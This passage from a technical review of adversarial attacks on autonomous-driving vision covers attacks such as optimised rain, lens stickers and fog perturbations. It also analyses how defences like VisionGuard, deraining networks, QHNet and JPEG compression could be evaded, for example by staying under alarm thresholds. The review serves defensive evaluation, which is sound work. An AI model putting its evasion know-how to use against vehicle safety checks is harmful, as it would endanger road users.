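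Results from surveillance cameras show how hard it is to set the threshold. In a test on public images, the method in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* raised no false alarms but detected only 6.5% of the disturbed images, and 19.5% of those with an obstructed lens. Three simpler methods, one of them based on frame differences, raised false alarms on 34% to 35% of normal images. The test used still images, so it did not measure how much checking for persistence over time would help.

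### VisionGuard and the motion of the car

In *VisionGuard*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) check the car's motion rather than the image. They argue that an attack on a stop sign rarely works in every frame, so the detections flicker, the car brakes unevenly, and its motion becomes hard to predict. VisionGuard predicts the car's motion from its earlier motion, using only GPS and an inertial measurement unit, which records acceleration and rotation. The defence assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with either sensor.

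A Kalman filter, which weighs each measurement against the laws of motion, first produces a corrected position, heading and speed, written S_t. A statistical forecasting model called ARIMA then makes two predictions. The short-term one looks one step ahead from five past states spread over 25 frames. The long-term one uses the last five frames to predict the next five. VisionGuard measures how far each prediction is from the corrected state:

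r₁ = ‖S_t − S_t^short‖ and r₂ = ‖S_t − S_t^long‖

If r₁ exceeds a threshold w₁ and r₂ exceeds w₂ in the same step, a warning period of l steps begins. During this period the system adds up r₁ + r₂, and if the total exceeds a third threshold h, it reports an attack and the car brakes. Otherwise the total returns to zero. The warning period is needed because ordinary braking at a red light also produces a sudden deviation.

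In the main simulations, w₁ was 0.2, w₂ was 0.4 and h was 10. With a typical warning period of 50 steps, the two deviations can average almost 0.2 per step without an alarm. An attack never starts the count if it keeps either deviation below its threshold.

Han and colleagues say that they evaluated nine attacks. Their main results cover seven combinations of attack and aim, from six attack methods:

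| Attack | What the attacker alters | Error | Alarm at frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP | Light projected on a stop sign | Sign missed | 65 |
| RP2 | Poster or stickers on a stop sign | Sign misread | 65 |
| ShapeShifter | Pattern printed on a stop sign | Sign misread | 65 |
| ShapeShifter | Pattern printed on a stop sign | Sign missed | 50 |
| AdvCam | Natural-looking pattern on a stop sign | Sign misread | 50 |
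| Nested-AE | Printed patch | Non-existent sign detected | 35 |
| MSF-adv | Shape of a 3D-printed bench | Bench missed by camera and lidar | 60 |

VisionGuard detected all six attacks in every run, with ten runs per attack, but none of the six puts anything on the lens or imitates weather. Han and colleagues list the Translucent Patch and Poltergeist, which uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, in their review of earlier attacks, but they report no detection results for either. They include rain and fog only as background conditions, in which VisionGuard still detected SLAP, RP2 and ShapeShifter every time.

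In a road test, the team drove a small unmanned vehicle at 5 metres per second towards a stop sign with a printed SLAP pattern, starting 10 metres away. VisionGuard detected the attack in all 30 runs. With unaltered signs, the false-alarm rate was 0% in one position and 3.3% in the other. In the run shown in the paper, the alarm came at frame 40 of a 30-frame-per-second video. At constant speed, the vehicle would then have been about 3.3 metres from the sign, which would leave little room to stop at higher speeds. The accumulated deviations under attack were 7.13 and 8.29, below the simulation threshold of 10, so the road test must have used a lower threshold.

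The false-alarm figures come from few runs. In one simulated test at 45 km/h, VisionGuard caught 20 of 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 normal runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. A longer warning period raised the measured rate to 10%. In 30 videos of normal driving, VisionGuard raised one false alarm, when a very bumpy road blurred the image. Heavy rain and dense fog also caused false alarms in simulation, though Han and colleagues give no rate for them.

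They also varied the thresholds and measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. It would be close to 1 if VisionGuard separated the two groups as cleanly as the main results suggest.

The section on adaptive attacks in *VisionGuard* (2024) contains no attack optimised against VisionGuard itself. Han and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to make a physical attack work consistently, and they use the threshold experiments to show that the settings are stable. They concede that an attack steady enough to stay below the threshold w₂ would never trigger a warning. The released code includes saved sensor data for SLAP only, which limits what others can check.

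### Whether an attacker can stay consistent

The argument for all such checks is that an attacker must keep the deception consistent over time. Han and colleagues support this by proving that the chance of fooling a model in every frame falls exponentially with the number of frames. If an attack works with probability 0.9 in each frame and the frames are independent, it works in all 70 frames of an approach with probability 0.9^70, or about 0.06%. But neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a model that errs on one is likely to err on the next. An attacker also needs to fool the model only in the frames where the car would have to start braking.

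The team also watched videos of earlier attacks and found none that stayed consistent. Those attacks were designed to fool a recognition model, though, so their designers had little reason to optimise for smooth errors. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that is optimised for them. Its fixed camouflage uses the changing viewing angle to shift an object's estimated position coherently over time, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. The experiments, which used existing datasets and simulation, show that attacks can be optimised for coherence, but the paper still lists checks over time and across sensors as possible defences.

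Some defences have had more demanding tests. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's path fits its class. PercepGuard also uses the speed of the camera's own car to make evasion harder for attackers who know the defence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report that PhySense, another consistency check, withstands adaptive attacks. Both defences apply to objects whose appearance or movement can be examined.

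PercepGuard checks an object's track, so it can't check a sign that the detector never reports. In Han and colleagues' comparison, it caught every ShapeShifter run but no SLAP run, in which the sign was hidden. VisionGuard caught the hidden signs because they were hidden only intermittently. An attack that makes the road look empty is probably the easiest to keep consistent over time. If a sign were hidden from the first frame to the last, the car would drive on smoothly, and ARIMA predicts smooth motion best.

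For an attacker, marks on the lens have an advantage over a pattern on a sign, because they do not shrink with distance or turn away from the camera. But the sign grows and drifts across the image as the car approaches, so it passes behind different marks. If each frame independently had the 42% miss rate from the filmed test of the Translucent Patch, a system that accepts a sign after three detections in ten frames would still find it 98% of the time.

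The real figure is probably lower, because misses are likely to cluster in frames where a blotch covers the sign, and an attacker could place the blotches to hide the sign at the moments that matter for braking. Tests of lens attacks should therefore report how many frames in a row the detector misses, as well as the share it misses overall.

### Three cameras and two frames

End-to-end driving systems turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, often without a list of objects that a monitor could check. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues built a fast detector for these systems that uses only camera images (*AD²*, February 2026). They first attacked two driving systems in a simulator, on a 1,130-metre route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other violations.

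Continuous blur of the kind Poltergeist causes reduced the score of a system called Transfuser from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only one frame in eleven, about two per second, reduced it to 36. The scores are noisy, however, as the other system, Interfuser, scored 74 without any attack and 100 when strong coloured stripes appeared in every eleventh frame.

A detector by Sahu and colleagues reduces each image from three cameras to 64 numbers. One module compares the cameras with each other, and a second compares the current frame with the previous one. The detector labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that create ghost objects. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 pairs of frames from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test pair correctly, including 1,780 normal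 ones, in 0.16 milliseconds each.

These were the same three attack types in the same simulator, and none imitated weather or dirt. Blur comes closest to a wet lens, but it was the easiest to detect, since a simple measure of image focus caught every case. Two general anomaly detectors that had not learned the attacks did much worse, classifying only about 40% of cases correctly. AD² may also have learned what the three attacks look like, rather than how to detect inconsistency. In some of its examples, the attack was present in both frames, and the attack model disturbs all the cameras together. The test therefore did not cover the case where overlapping cameras should help most, when one lens is dirty and its neighbours are clean.

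Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector. They consider an adaptive attack difficult because it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is reasonable for attacks that use such signals, but it does not apply to lens stickers, which require only a printer.

### Other cameras, radar and lidar

Where two cameras' views overlap, their images should match, and dirt on one lens makes them differ. Han and colleagues describe an earlier method that detects optical attacks by comparing disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two cameras' images. In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) combine two fields of view with sequences of frames, and aim to defend against glare, rain and dirt as well as digital attacks.

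A second camera is especially useful for checking signs and traffic lights, because radar cannot read the word "stop" and neither radar nor ordinary lidar can tell a red light from a green one. Apart from other cameras, the only check on these objects is a map that records where signs and lights stand. Radar and lidar are more useful when an attack hides a car or a pedestrian, because they can detect a solid object.

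The car must then decide which sensor to trust. Many systems leave this to a fusion network, which combines the sensors' data before detecting objects. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five such systems under attack and found that they depended strongly on the camera, while their filtering and weighting steps limited the influence of the sparse radar signal. Having a second sensor did not by itself make them robust. The paper recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately and explicitly checking the sensors against each other.

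*RAF* (2026) estimates the reliability of each pixel in the camera image and suppresses features that weather has corrupted. On K-Radar, a dataset recorded in real bad weather, this improved detection over systems that used only lidar and radar. The result covers only natural weather. An attacker might add marks that fool the detector while the pixels still count as reliable, or marks that make the system distrust the part of the image showing a traffic light, whose signal radar cannot supply.

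RAF does not yet estimate the reliability of lidar and radar, although they degrade too. *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet* (2025) notes that dust and dirt on a lidar's window can severely impair it, and that public data on the problem are scarce. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a toolkit for injecting faults into several types of sensor, which could help test comparisons between sensors when more than one is impaired.

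Fog is the hardest case because it affects cameras and lidar together. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of objects in clear weather, and their errors are independent. Both then miss 0.25% of objects, and they disagree about 9.5%. If fog raises each sensor's miss rate to 40%, both miss 16% of objects, and comparing the two sensors can't reveal those errors. They also disagree about 48% of objects, so an alarm based on disagreement would sound almost constantly. Engineers could raise the alarm's threshold in fog, but an attacker could then wait for a foggy day. Fog affects radar less, so radar is the more useful second sensor in those conditions, provided the fusion system gives it enough weight.

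## Removing rain before recognition, and attacks on the removal step

An alarm or a second sensor can show that a camera image is unreliable, but a car cannot stop every time it rains, so engineers also try to repair the image before the recognition model receives it. A deraining network learns to do this from pairs of clean and rainy images of the same scene. Such pairs are rarely possible to photograph, so researchers usually add synthetic rain to clean photographs.

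Deraining could help against attackers as well as weather. But the deraining network is also a neural network, so it may itself be vulnerable to attack, and the recognition model receives only its output.

### From noise to optimised rain

Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, developed an attack that imitates rain and a defence. The attack's optimiser had to be able to adjust the rain's properties by gradient, so they generated the streaks from noise instead of taking them from a library of rain images.

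A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, which is why it appears as a streak. To imitate this, Zhai and colleagues fill an image with random bright values and then set all but a small share of the pixels to zero. In the main experiments they keep 0.5%, which would leave about 250 dots in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. They then shift the dots in small steps along one direction and add up the shifted copies:

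R = Σ k_i T_i(N), for i from 0 to n

N is the noise image, T_i shifts it by i steps, and k_i is the weight of the shifted copy. Each dot has its own weights, so streaks can differ in brightness and smoothness. The rainy image is the sum of the clean image and the rain layer, x' = x + R. This model leaves out how drops bend and reflect light.

The attack adjusts the dots, the direction and length of the shift, and the weights. In each of 20 rounds, it generates rain, computes the classifier's loss, and changes these parameters to raise the loss. It keeps the image with the highest loss. Limits on the density, shift and weights keep the rain plausible, and 30 volunteers rated the result about as realistic as rain from a physics-based renderer.

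Zhai and colleagues also checked whether the attack works only because it adds a lot of rain. They compared it with ordinary simulated rain whose streaks cover the same area, on 1,000 images. The optimiser had access to Inception v3 only, so the other three columns show transfer attacks:

| Rain | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, ordinary | 39.3% | 38.5% | 36.4% | 38.8% |
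| Light, optimised | 81.5% | 46.7% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Heavier, ordinary | 45.5% | 43.2% | 41.6% | 44.0% |
| Heavier, optimised | 98.6% | 54.3% | 50.1% | 62.5% |

At the heavier setting, ordinary rain fooled the undefended Inception v3 on 45.5% of images and optimised rain on 98.6%. On the other classifiers, optimisation added only 8.5 to 18.5 percentage points, so most of their errors would have occurred in ordinary rain too.

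The comparison matches the area of the streaks but not their brightness, and the ordinary rain came from a different renderer, so some of the gap may reflect how the streaks look. The success rates also seem to include images that the classifier got wrong without any rain. Inception v3's accuracy in the heavier ordinary rain was 54.5%, exactly 100% minus the reported success rate, and it already misclassified 4.1% of the clean images.

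On the driving dataset KITTI, the same rain also cut the mean average precision of a Faster R-CNN object detector from 74.6% to 5.6%, and that of a version with a different backbone network from 78.4% to 18.2%. The attack also fooled adversarially trained classifiers on more than half of the images.

The team tried a physical version with a watering can and an electric fan, setting the amount and direction of the water to match the optimised rain. The physical rain fooled the detector in the example they show, but they give no success rate. They also could not reproduce the optimised brightness of the streaks.

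### Training a deraining network on optimised rain

For the defence, Zhai and colleagues add optimised rain to the training data of a deraining network. For each training image, they generate several optimised rain layers, each from fresh noise. They draw random positive weights w_i that add up to 1 and mix the layers:

R_mix = Σ w_i R_i

They add the mixture to either the clean image or its ordinary rainy version, and the network learns to recover the clean image.

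Mixing makes the rain more varied but probably weakens the attack. With three layers and equal weights, each streak keeps a third of its brightness, and nobody has optimised the mixture as a whole. The layers were also made to fool a recognition model, but the network being trained removes rain. The method is therefore closer to weather augmentation with difficult examples than to adversarial training.

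Zhai and colleagues tested the defence on four classifiers with two deraining networks. The results for one of these, PReNet, were as follows:

| Images | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary rain | 54.5% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary rain, after PReNet | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary rain, after PReNet trained with optimised rain | 85.6% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 87.2% |

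Rain lowered Inception v3's accuracy by 41.4 percentage points. Ordinary deraining recovered about two thirds of this loss, and the version trained with extra data recovered three quarters. The other deraining network, EfDeRain, gave almost the same results, with 82.9% accuracy without the extra training data and 85.8% with it.

Zhai and colleagues did not test the classifiers with the version of PReNet trained on mixed layers of ordinary rain, so it is unclear whether the last three points come from the optimised rain or simply from more varied rain. A separate test of image quality suggests that variety matters. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures in decibels how close a restored image is to the clean original, and a gain of 10 dB means that the mean squared error is ten times smaller. On a heavy-rain dataset called Rain100H, PReNet scored 29.44 dB after ordinary training, 30.10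 dB with mixed layers of ordinary rain, and 30.65 dB with mixed layers of optimised rain. More than half of the improvement came without optimisation. On another dataset, however, mixing ordinary layers made the result slightly worse.

A bigger gap is that the recognition test used only ordinary rain, at the heavier setting that Zhai and colleagues call NormalRain2. They did not report how well the classifiers recognise images with optimised rain after deraining, which would have been the easiest test of the defence. They also did not optimise any rain through the deraining network. The attack's 98.6% success rate and the defended classifier's 85.6% accuracy were therefore measured on different rain, so the second figure does not show that the defence stops the attack.

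An adaptive test would have needed little new work, because the rain generator already supplies gradients and the attacker could have optimised through the deraining network and the classifier together. Such an attack might find streaks that the deraining network leaves because they resemble a pole or a lane marking, or streaks that make it erase a real edge along with the rain.

### Small changes that disrupt deraining

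Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked deraining networks directly, but with small-norm changes instead of optimised rain. They add a change δ to an already rainy image, where it is hard to see among the streaks. They compute δ using 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The attack has two versions. The first makes the restored image as different as possible, pixel by pixel, from what the deraining network g would have produced without the attack:

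maximise ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The second version replaces the pixel difference with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images. Yu and colleagues intend this version to disturb machine recognition, though neither version uses the recognition model that comes after deraining.

They attacked six deraining networks on two datasets with synthetic rain. One dataset, RainCityscape, has labelled street scenes, so they could also measure the effect on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and on pedestrian detection. They averaged the results over the four bounds.

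Under the pixel attack, the networks' output was worse than the untreated rainy images. The untreated images in RainCityscape scored 19.71 dB, and MPRNet, the best of the six networks without an attack, raised this to 36.31 dB. Under attack, MPRNet's output scored 12.76 dB, and the other five networks scored between 11.13 and 13.21 dB. In terms of typical error per pixel, MPRNet normally reduces an error of about 26 brightness levels to about 4, but under attack it increased the error to about 59, although the attacker changed no pixel by more than 8 levels.

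The feature attack changed the pixels less than the pixel attack did, leaving the images about as far from the originals as untreated rainy images, but in most cases it harmed recognition more. For MPRNet, mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true segments) was 0.39 under the pixel attack and 0.25 under the feature attack. A bound of 2 levels was enough to make segmentation fail, while pedestrian detection was less affected.

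### A more robust deraining network

Yu and colleagues then tested which parts of the deraining networks help under attack. They compared networks that remove rain in one to 17 successive stages, keeping the total at about three million parameters. One or two stages gave the best image quality under attack, while three gave the best recognition. Attention modules, which weight the network's features by importance, improved robustness, as did combining filters that cover wider areas of the image.

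One common design feature, predicting a mask of the rain as well as the clean image, had the opposite effect in JORDER-E, another of the six. Without this extra task, its score on Rain100H under the pixel attack rose from 10.91 to 15.37 dB. Extra information about the rain can therefore make the network easier to disrupt even when it helps in normal use.

The largest improvement in image quality came from adversarial training. During training, an inner optimiser looks for the small change that alters the restored image most, and the network learns to keep its output stable:

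L_adv = λ max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂, over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets the balance between robustness and normal performance. Yu and colleagues combined this loss with MPRNet, attention modules, wider filters and three stages. The table gives the results on RainCityscape, including those for two versions with one part removed. Structural similarity measures image quality and has a maximum of 1.

| Measure | MPRNet | Full robust design | Without adversarial loss | Without attention |
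|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity, no attack | 0.981 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| PSNR, pixel attack | 12.8 dB | 22.8 dB | 12.7 dB | 18.8 dB |
| Segmentation, pixel attack | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Segmentation, feature attack | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Pedestrian detection, pixel attack | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Pedestrian detection, feature attack | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

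Segmentation improved far more than pedestrian detection. Adversarial training alone does not explain this, since the version without attention did slightly worse on segmentation than the original MPRNet. The defence also lowers image quality when there is no attack, which would affect a car on every rainy drive.

These tests are partly adaptive. Yu and colleagues computed the attack separately for each network, including the robust one, using that network's own gradients. However, they attacked only the deraining network, so the loss of recognition accuracy is a side effect. An attacker who also targeted the segmentation model could probably do more damage with a change of the same size. Yu and colleagues also trained the robust network on the kind of change they used to test it, and they did not optimise the rain itself.

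Yu and colleagues demonstrate four more attacks on example images. One alters only the parts of the image that already contain rain, and another makes the network leave the rain in the picture. A third targets a single object, so that a cyclist is labelled as ground. The fourth makes segmentation fail while the restored image still looks good to people. The robust design withstood all four in the examples shown, but these examples do not show how often it would.

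In *Magic ELF*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the pixel and feature attacks on their own deraining network. They describe it as more robust than its competitors, but the main paper gives no figures for this. The paper does show that deraining improves detection in synthetic rain. On one dataset, recall with the YOLOv3 detector rose from 29.6% to 40.4%.

### The Quaternion-Hadamard defence

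*Quaternion-Hadamard Network* (Frants and Again, 2025) puts another network, QHNet, in front of the deraining network instead of retraining it. QHNet removes small-norm changes from the image before the next network removes rain, snow or haze. It uses quaternions, numbers with four parts, to process the three colour values of a pixel together. A Hadamard transform rewrites the data as sums and differences, and a thresholding step then treats large and small values differently to separate noise from the picture. QHNet subtracts the estimated noise from the original image.

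Frants and Again tested it against fast gradient attacks with one, five or ten steps. These are the PSNR values for the ten-step attack:

| Task and network | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with QHNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, Restormer | 29.6 dB | 15.2 dB | 27.2 dB |
| Rain, M3SNet | 29.3 dB | 14.5 dB | 26.2 dB |
| Snow, DSANet | 29.0 dB | 7.4 dB | 28.5 dB |
| Snow, OKNet | 29.1 dB | 5.5 dB | 24.6 dB |
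| Haze, DehazeFormer | 26.2 dB | 7.7 dB | 23.7 dB |

QHNet did better than a general denoiser and a super-resolution network, except under one-step attacks on dehazing, where the denoiser scored higher for three of the five networks.

None of these tests was adaptive. Frants and Agaian call the attacks white-box, but they computed the attacks on the rain-, snow- or haze-removal network alone and applied QHNet afterwards. They had also trained QHNet on the same types of attack against many of the same networks.

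The results suggest that the attacks were optimised against the undefended network alone. In 11 of 12 cases, image quality with QHNet was higher after ten attack steps than after five. Restormer, for instance, scored 26.5 dB after five steps and 27.2 dB after ten. The extra steps made the attack stronger against the undefended network, but probably also left a pattern that QHNet could remove more easily. If an attacker optimised through both networks, more steps would normally do more harm.

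Frants and Again argue that the thresholding step stops gradient-based attacks because it is not differentiable. This argument is weak because the function has a usable gradient on either side of the jump at the threshold. With their published example coefficients, its slope is about 1 above the threshold and about 0.7 near zero. To train QHNet, they also replace the jump with a smooth approximation, which an attacker could use to compute gradients. Athalye and colleagues used this method to break earlier defences that relied on missing gradients.

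Frants and Agaian measured only how similar the restored images were to the originals, so even passing an adaptive test would not show whether QHNet protects recognition. QHNet is also not designed to stop the attack with optimised rain, because it is supposed to remove faint noise and leave rain for the next network.

### Whether restoration helps detection in natural rain

Deraining does not always help in ordinary weather, which weakens the case for it. In synthetic rain, though, the gains are often large. In *Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024), deraining raised a vehicle detector's recall from 0.54 to 0.90 on one synthetic dataset, with a small loss of precision. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) also reports better detection on real images of rain and haze.

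Restoring images before detection can help much less on real photographs than on images with synthetic weather. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), restoration raised a YOLOv10 detector's mean average precision from 50.5 to 77.9 on a benchmark with added haze, but only from 42.6 to 45.5 on RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs. A method that ties the restoration and detection networks together more closely did better, scoring 82.5 and 49.2.

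For real rain, the most informative comparison comes from Sun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised State-Space Model with Dynamic Stacking Filter for Real-World Video Deraining*. They collected 57 rainy video clips from the internet, with 10,258 frames, and labelled 33,077 objects. They then ran two detectors on the original frames and on the output of eight deraining methods, including their own. YOLOv3 examines one frame at a time, while MEGA combines information from several. The table shows the mean average precision for some of the methods:

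| Frames | YOLOv3 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with rain | 39.73 | 44.69 |
| After SLDNet | 41.59 | 42.06 |
| After DRSformer | 39.10 | 44.01 |
| After RainMamba | 40.67 | 44.22 |
| After the network by Sun and colleagues | 42.51 | 46.27 |

Six of the seven earlier methods helped YOLOv3, but all seven made MEGA worse. SLDNet was the best of the seven for one detector and the worst for the other. A detector that combines frames may already be able to compensate for a passing rain streak, in which case the errors deraining introduces harm detection more than the rain it removes. Only the method by Sun and colleagues improved both detectors, by less than three points each.

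Average scores also hide harm to individual images. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) added synthetic rain to 200 photographs at three strengths and restored them with a deraining network. In 32.5% of cases, deraining increased the detector's loss. In one example, the detector correctly identified a cow in the rainy image but labelled it a horse, with higher confidence, after deraining.

Pham's system, TaskGuard, decides for each image whether to use the restored version. It compares the restoration's changes with the detector's gradient, which shows where the detector is sensitive. On the synthetic rain, it reduced the share of harmful restorations to 7.7%, with a small loss of average precision. On 198 photographs of natural rain, restoring every image raised average precision from 0.358 to 0.382. TaskGuard restored only eight of them and still reached 0.377, so a few images accounted for most of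 the benefit.

Making an image look better does not always make its objects easier to recognise. In *RainDancer* (2026), the network with the best image quality came second in detection. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) found missed objects and false detections in real driving scenes processed by two earlier deraining networks. According to *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026), a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues also found that visually restoring images did not necessarily give the best detection.

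Training the detector on bad weather may be a better use of effort than restoring the images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that restoration helped drone detectors trained on clear images, particularly in moderate and severe fog. Restoration made much less difference once the training data included fog.

### Drops and stains on the lens

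The deraining networks described so far remove streaks from falling rain, and good results on streaks are weak evidence of how well they remove drops that stay on the lens. Researchers have studied lens drops separately. Eigen, Krishnan and Fergus published a method in 2013 for restoring photographs taken through a dirty or wet window, and Qian and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network in 2018 to remove raindrops from single images.

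How well any such method can work depends on the type of mark. Under the blend model from the first section, a network that knew a stain's opacity a and colour c could recover the clean pixel x from the recorded pixel x' exactly:

x = (x' − ac) / (1 − a)

In the earlier example, a stain of brightness 50 and opacity 0.4 turned a pixel of brightness 200 into one of 140. The formula recovers the original value, (140 − 20) / 0.6 = 200, but it also multiplies any camera noise by 1/(1 − a), which is about 1.7 for this stain and 10 for one with opacity 0.9. The Translucent Patch never exceeds an opacity of 0.4 in its main experiments, so input cleaning should in principle undo most of the patch's effect. The network would still have to find the faint blotches and estimate their opacity and colour.

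The blur from a clear drop is harder to undo. A strong enough blur makes a 3 and an 8 on a speed-limit sign look nearly the same. The network then has to fill in the digit from patterns in its training data, so an attacker can control which detail it fills in by choosing where to put the drop.

Video can supply the missing detail if the scene moves behind the drop. Sun and colleagues use this idea for falling rain. They align seven neighbouring frames and, for part of the training, use the median value of each pixel in place of a clean image. A streak covers a given point in only a few frames, so the median removes it. For a lens drop 20 pixels wide, the scene would have to shift about 7 pixels per frame for each point to be clear in at least four of the seven frames. Objects at the side of the road may move that fast across the image, but a distant sign straight ahead barely moves. When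 the car is standing still, the method cannot remove the drop.

Guesmi and colleagues propose training a deraining network on the classifier's output. The proposal is untested, but it would at least reward the network for preserving the information the classifier uses. Their AdvRain sticker is a harder case than falling rain, though, because it affects the same pixels in every frame.

### What a cleaning network offers an attacker

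A deraining network can enlarge a small change before it reaches the recognition model, as happened in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. This could undermine adversarial training of the recognition model, because a model trained to tolerate changes of 8 levels has no particular protection against the much larger changes the deraining network produces.

If the deraining network runs all the time, an attacker can also target it in dry weather. Turning it on only when it rains would reduce this risk, but the attacker can then try to trigger the rain sensor or wait for rain. Choosing between the original and restored image, as TaskGuard does, has a similar weakness. TaskGuard bases its choice partly on what the detector finds in the restored image, so an attacker who can manipulate the restoration can also influence the choice.

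Cleaning can also remove evidence that other defences rely on. A soiling detector placed after the cleaning network may find nothing because the network has replaced the marks with the wrong content. Engineers should therefore run the detector on the original image. The restored picture may also mislead people who inspect it, as the attack that keeps the output pleasing shows.

Deraining may still make a system harder to fool with rain. Yu and colleagues could change every pixel separately, but an attacker limited to plausible streaks has far less freedom, and a good deraining network may remove most of the harmful streaks. Whether it does is an open question, which researchers could test by running Zhai and colleagues' attack on the classifier alone and then on the classifier and deraining network together, with the same limits on the rain. If the success rate in the second case stayed well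 below 98.6%, even with several optimisers and many random starting points, this would show that deraining protects against this attack.

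## Cleaning with compression, smoothing and generative models

A deraining network learns to remove one kind of weather. More general cleaning methods compress the image, smooth it, or replace it with a similar image from a generative model. Researchers adopted these methods to counter small-norm attacks, whose patterns often change from one pixel to the next. Fog and soft drops change slowly across the image, so these methods may not remove them.

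### FogFool

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FogFool, an attack that adds optimised fog to aerial photographs so that a classifier misidentifies the type of land use. The fog starts as Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique for drawing clouds and smoke. The program lays a grid over the image, gives each grid point a random direction, and interpolates smoothly between the points. It adds six such layers together, each with half the amplitude of the one before and details half as wide.

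Two blends then combine the resulting mask C with the clean image x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F = 0.8C + 0.2 and x' = 0.6F + 0.4x

The optimiser changes the mask in 20 steps. In each step, it raises or lowers every value by 1/255 to increase the classifier's loss, then blurs the mask slightly (σ = 0.7 pixels). Repeated blurring weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. If every step pushes in the same direction, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels can build up to about 14 steps' worth of change, but one that repeats every 4 pixels can build up to only slightly more than one step's worth.

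The optimised part of the fog can change a pixel by at most 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6 brightness levels. That is close to the usual small-norm bound of 8, but the fog also cuts the contrast of the scene to 40%, so relative to the scene, the pattern is as strong as a 24-level pattern in a clear photograph. Nobody could arrange real fog to match this pattern, so an attacker would have to alter the image file.

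On UCM, a dataset of 21 land-use classes, FogFool's success rate averaged 96.8% over eight classifiers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a standard suite of small-norm attacks, both averaged 99.8%. Most classifiers lost less than a tenth of their accuracy to fog of the same density without optimisation, so most of the damage comes from the optimisation. Fog optimised on three classifiers also fooled five others 83.7% of the time on a larger dataset and 51.6% on UCM.

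### What JPEG and smoothing did to the fog

Zhuang and colleagues then passed the attacked UCM images through JPEG compression at quality 50 and, separately, through total-variation smoothing. They give exact success rates for one classifier per filter:

| Attack | ResNet50, no defence | ResNet50, after JPEG | DenseNet121, no defence | DenseNet121, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 22.8% |
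| PGD | 100% | 21.6% | 100% | 23.8% |
| FogFool | 96.6% | 30.1% | 96.5% | 68.3% |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that FogFool resists both JPEG compression and smoothing better than the other attacks. The evidence for JPEG is weak, because compression removed more than two thirds of FogFool's successes on ResNet50 and left it only two percentage points, or about eight images, ahead of AutoAttack. The gap after smoothing is much larger.

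JPEG first separates brightness from colour and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns. After subtracting 128 from each value, it computes the strength of the pattern with u half-waves across the block and v half-waves down it:

F(u, v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σ x(i, j) cos((2i + 1)uπ/16) cos((2j + 1)vπ/16)

Here c(0) = 1/√2 and c is 1 otherwise. The loss of detail comes from rounding each strength to a multiple of a fixed step Q:

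F'(u, v) = Q(u, v) · round(F(u, v) / Q(u, v))

The rounding step Q is larger for finer patterns. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, Q is 11 for the broadest horizontal pattern and 99 for the finest diagonal one. In an otherwise flat part of the image, rounding erases the finest pattern unless its amplitude exceeds about 12 levels, but the broadest survives from about 1 level. JPEG therefore removes the finest patterns of a small-norm attack with a bound of 8 but lets broad fog through. It still stopped most of the attacks on ResNet50, so that classifier was probably reacting to the finer parts of the mask.

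Total-variation smoothing looks for an image z that stays close to the attacked image x' but has small differences between neighbouring pixels. In a common form, it solves

minimise Σ m(i, j)(z(i, j) − x'(i, j))² + λ Σ (|z(i+1, j) − z(i, j)| + |z(i, j+1) − z(i, j)|)

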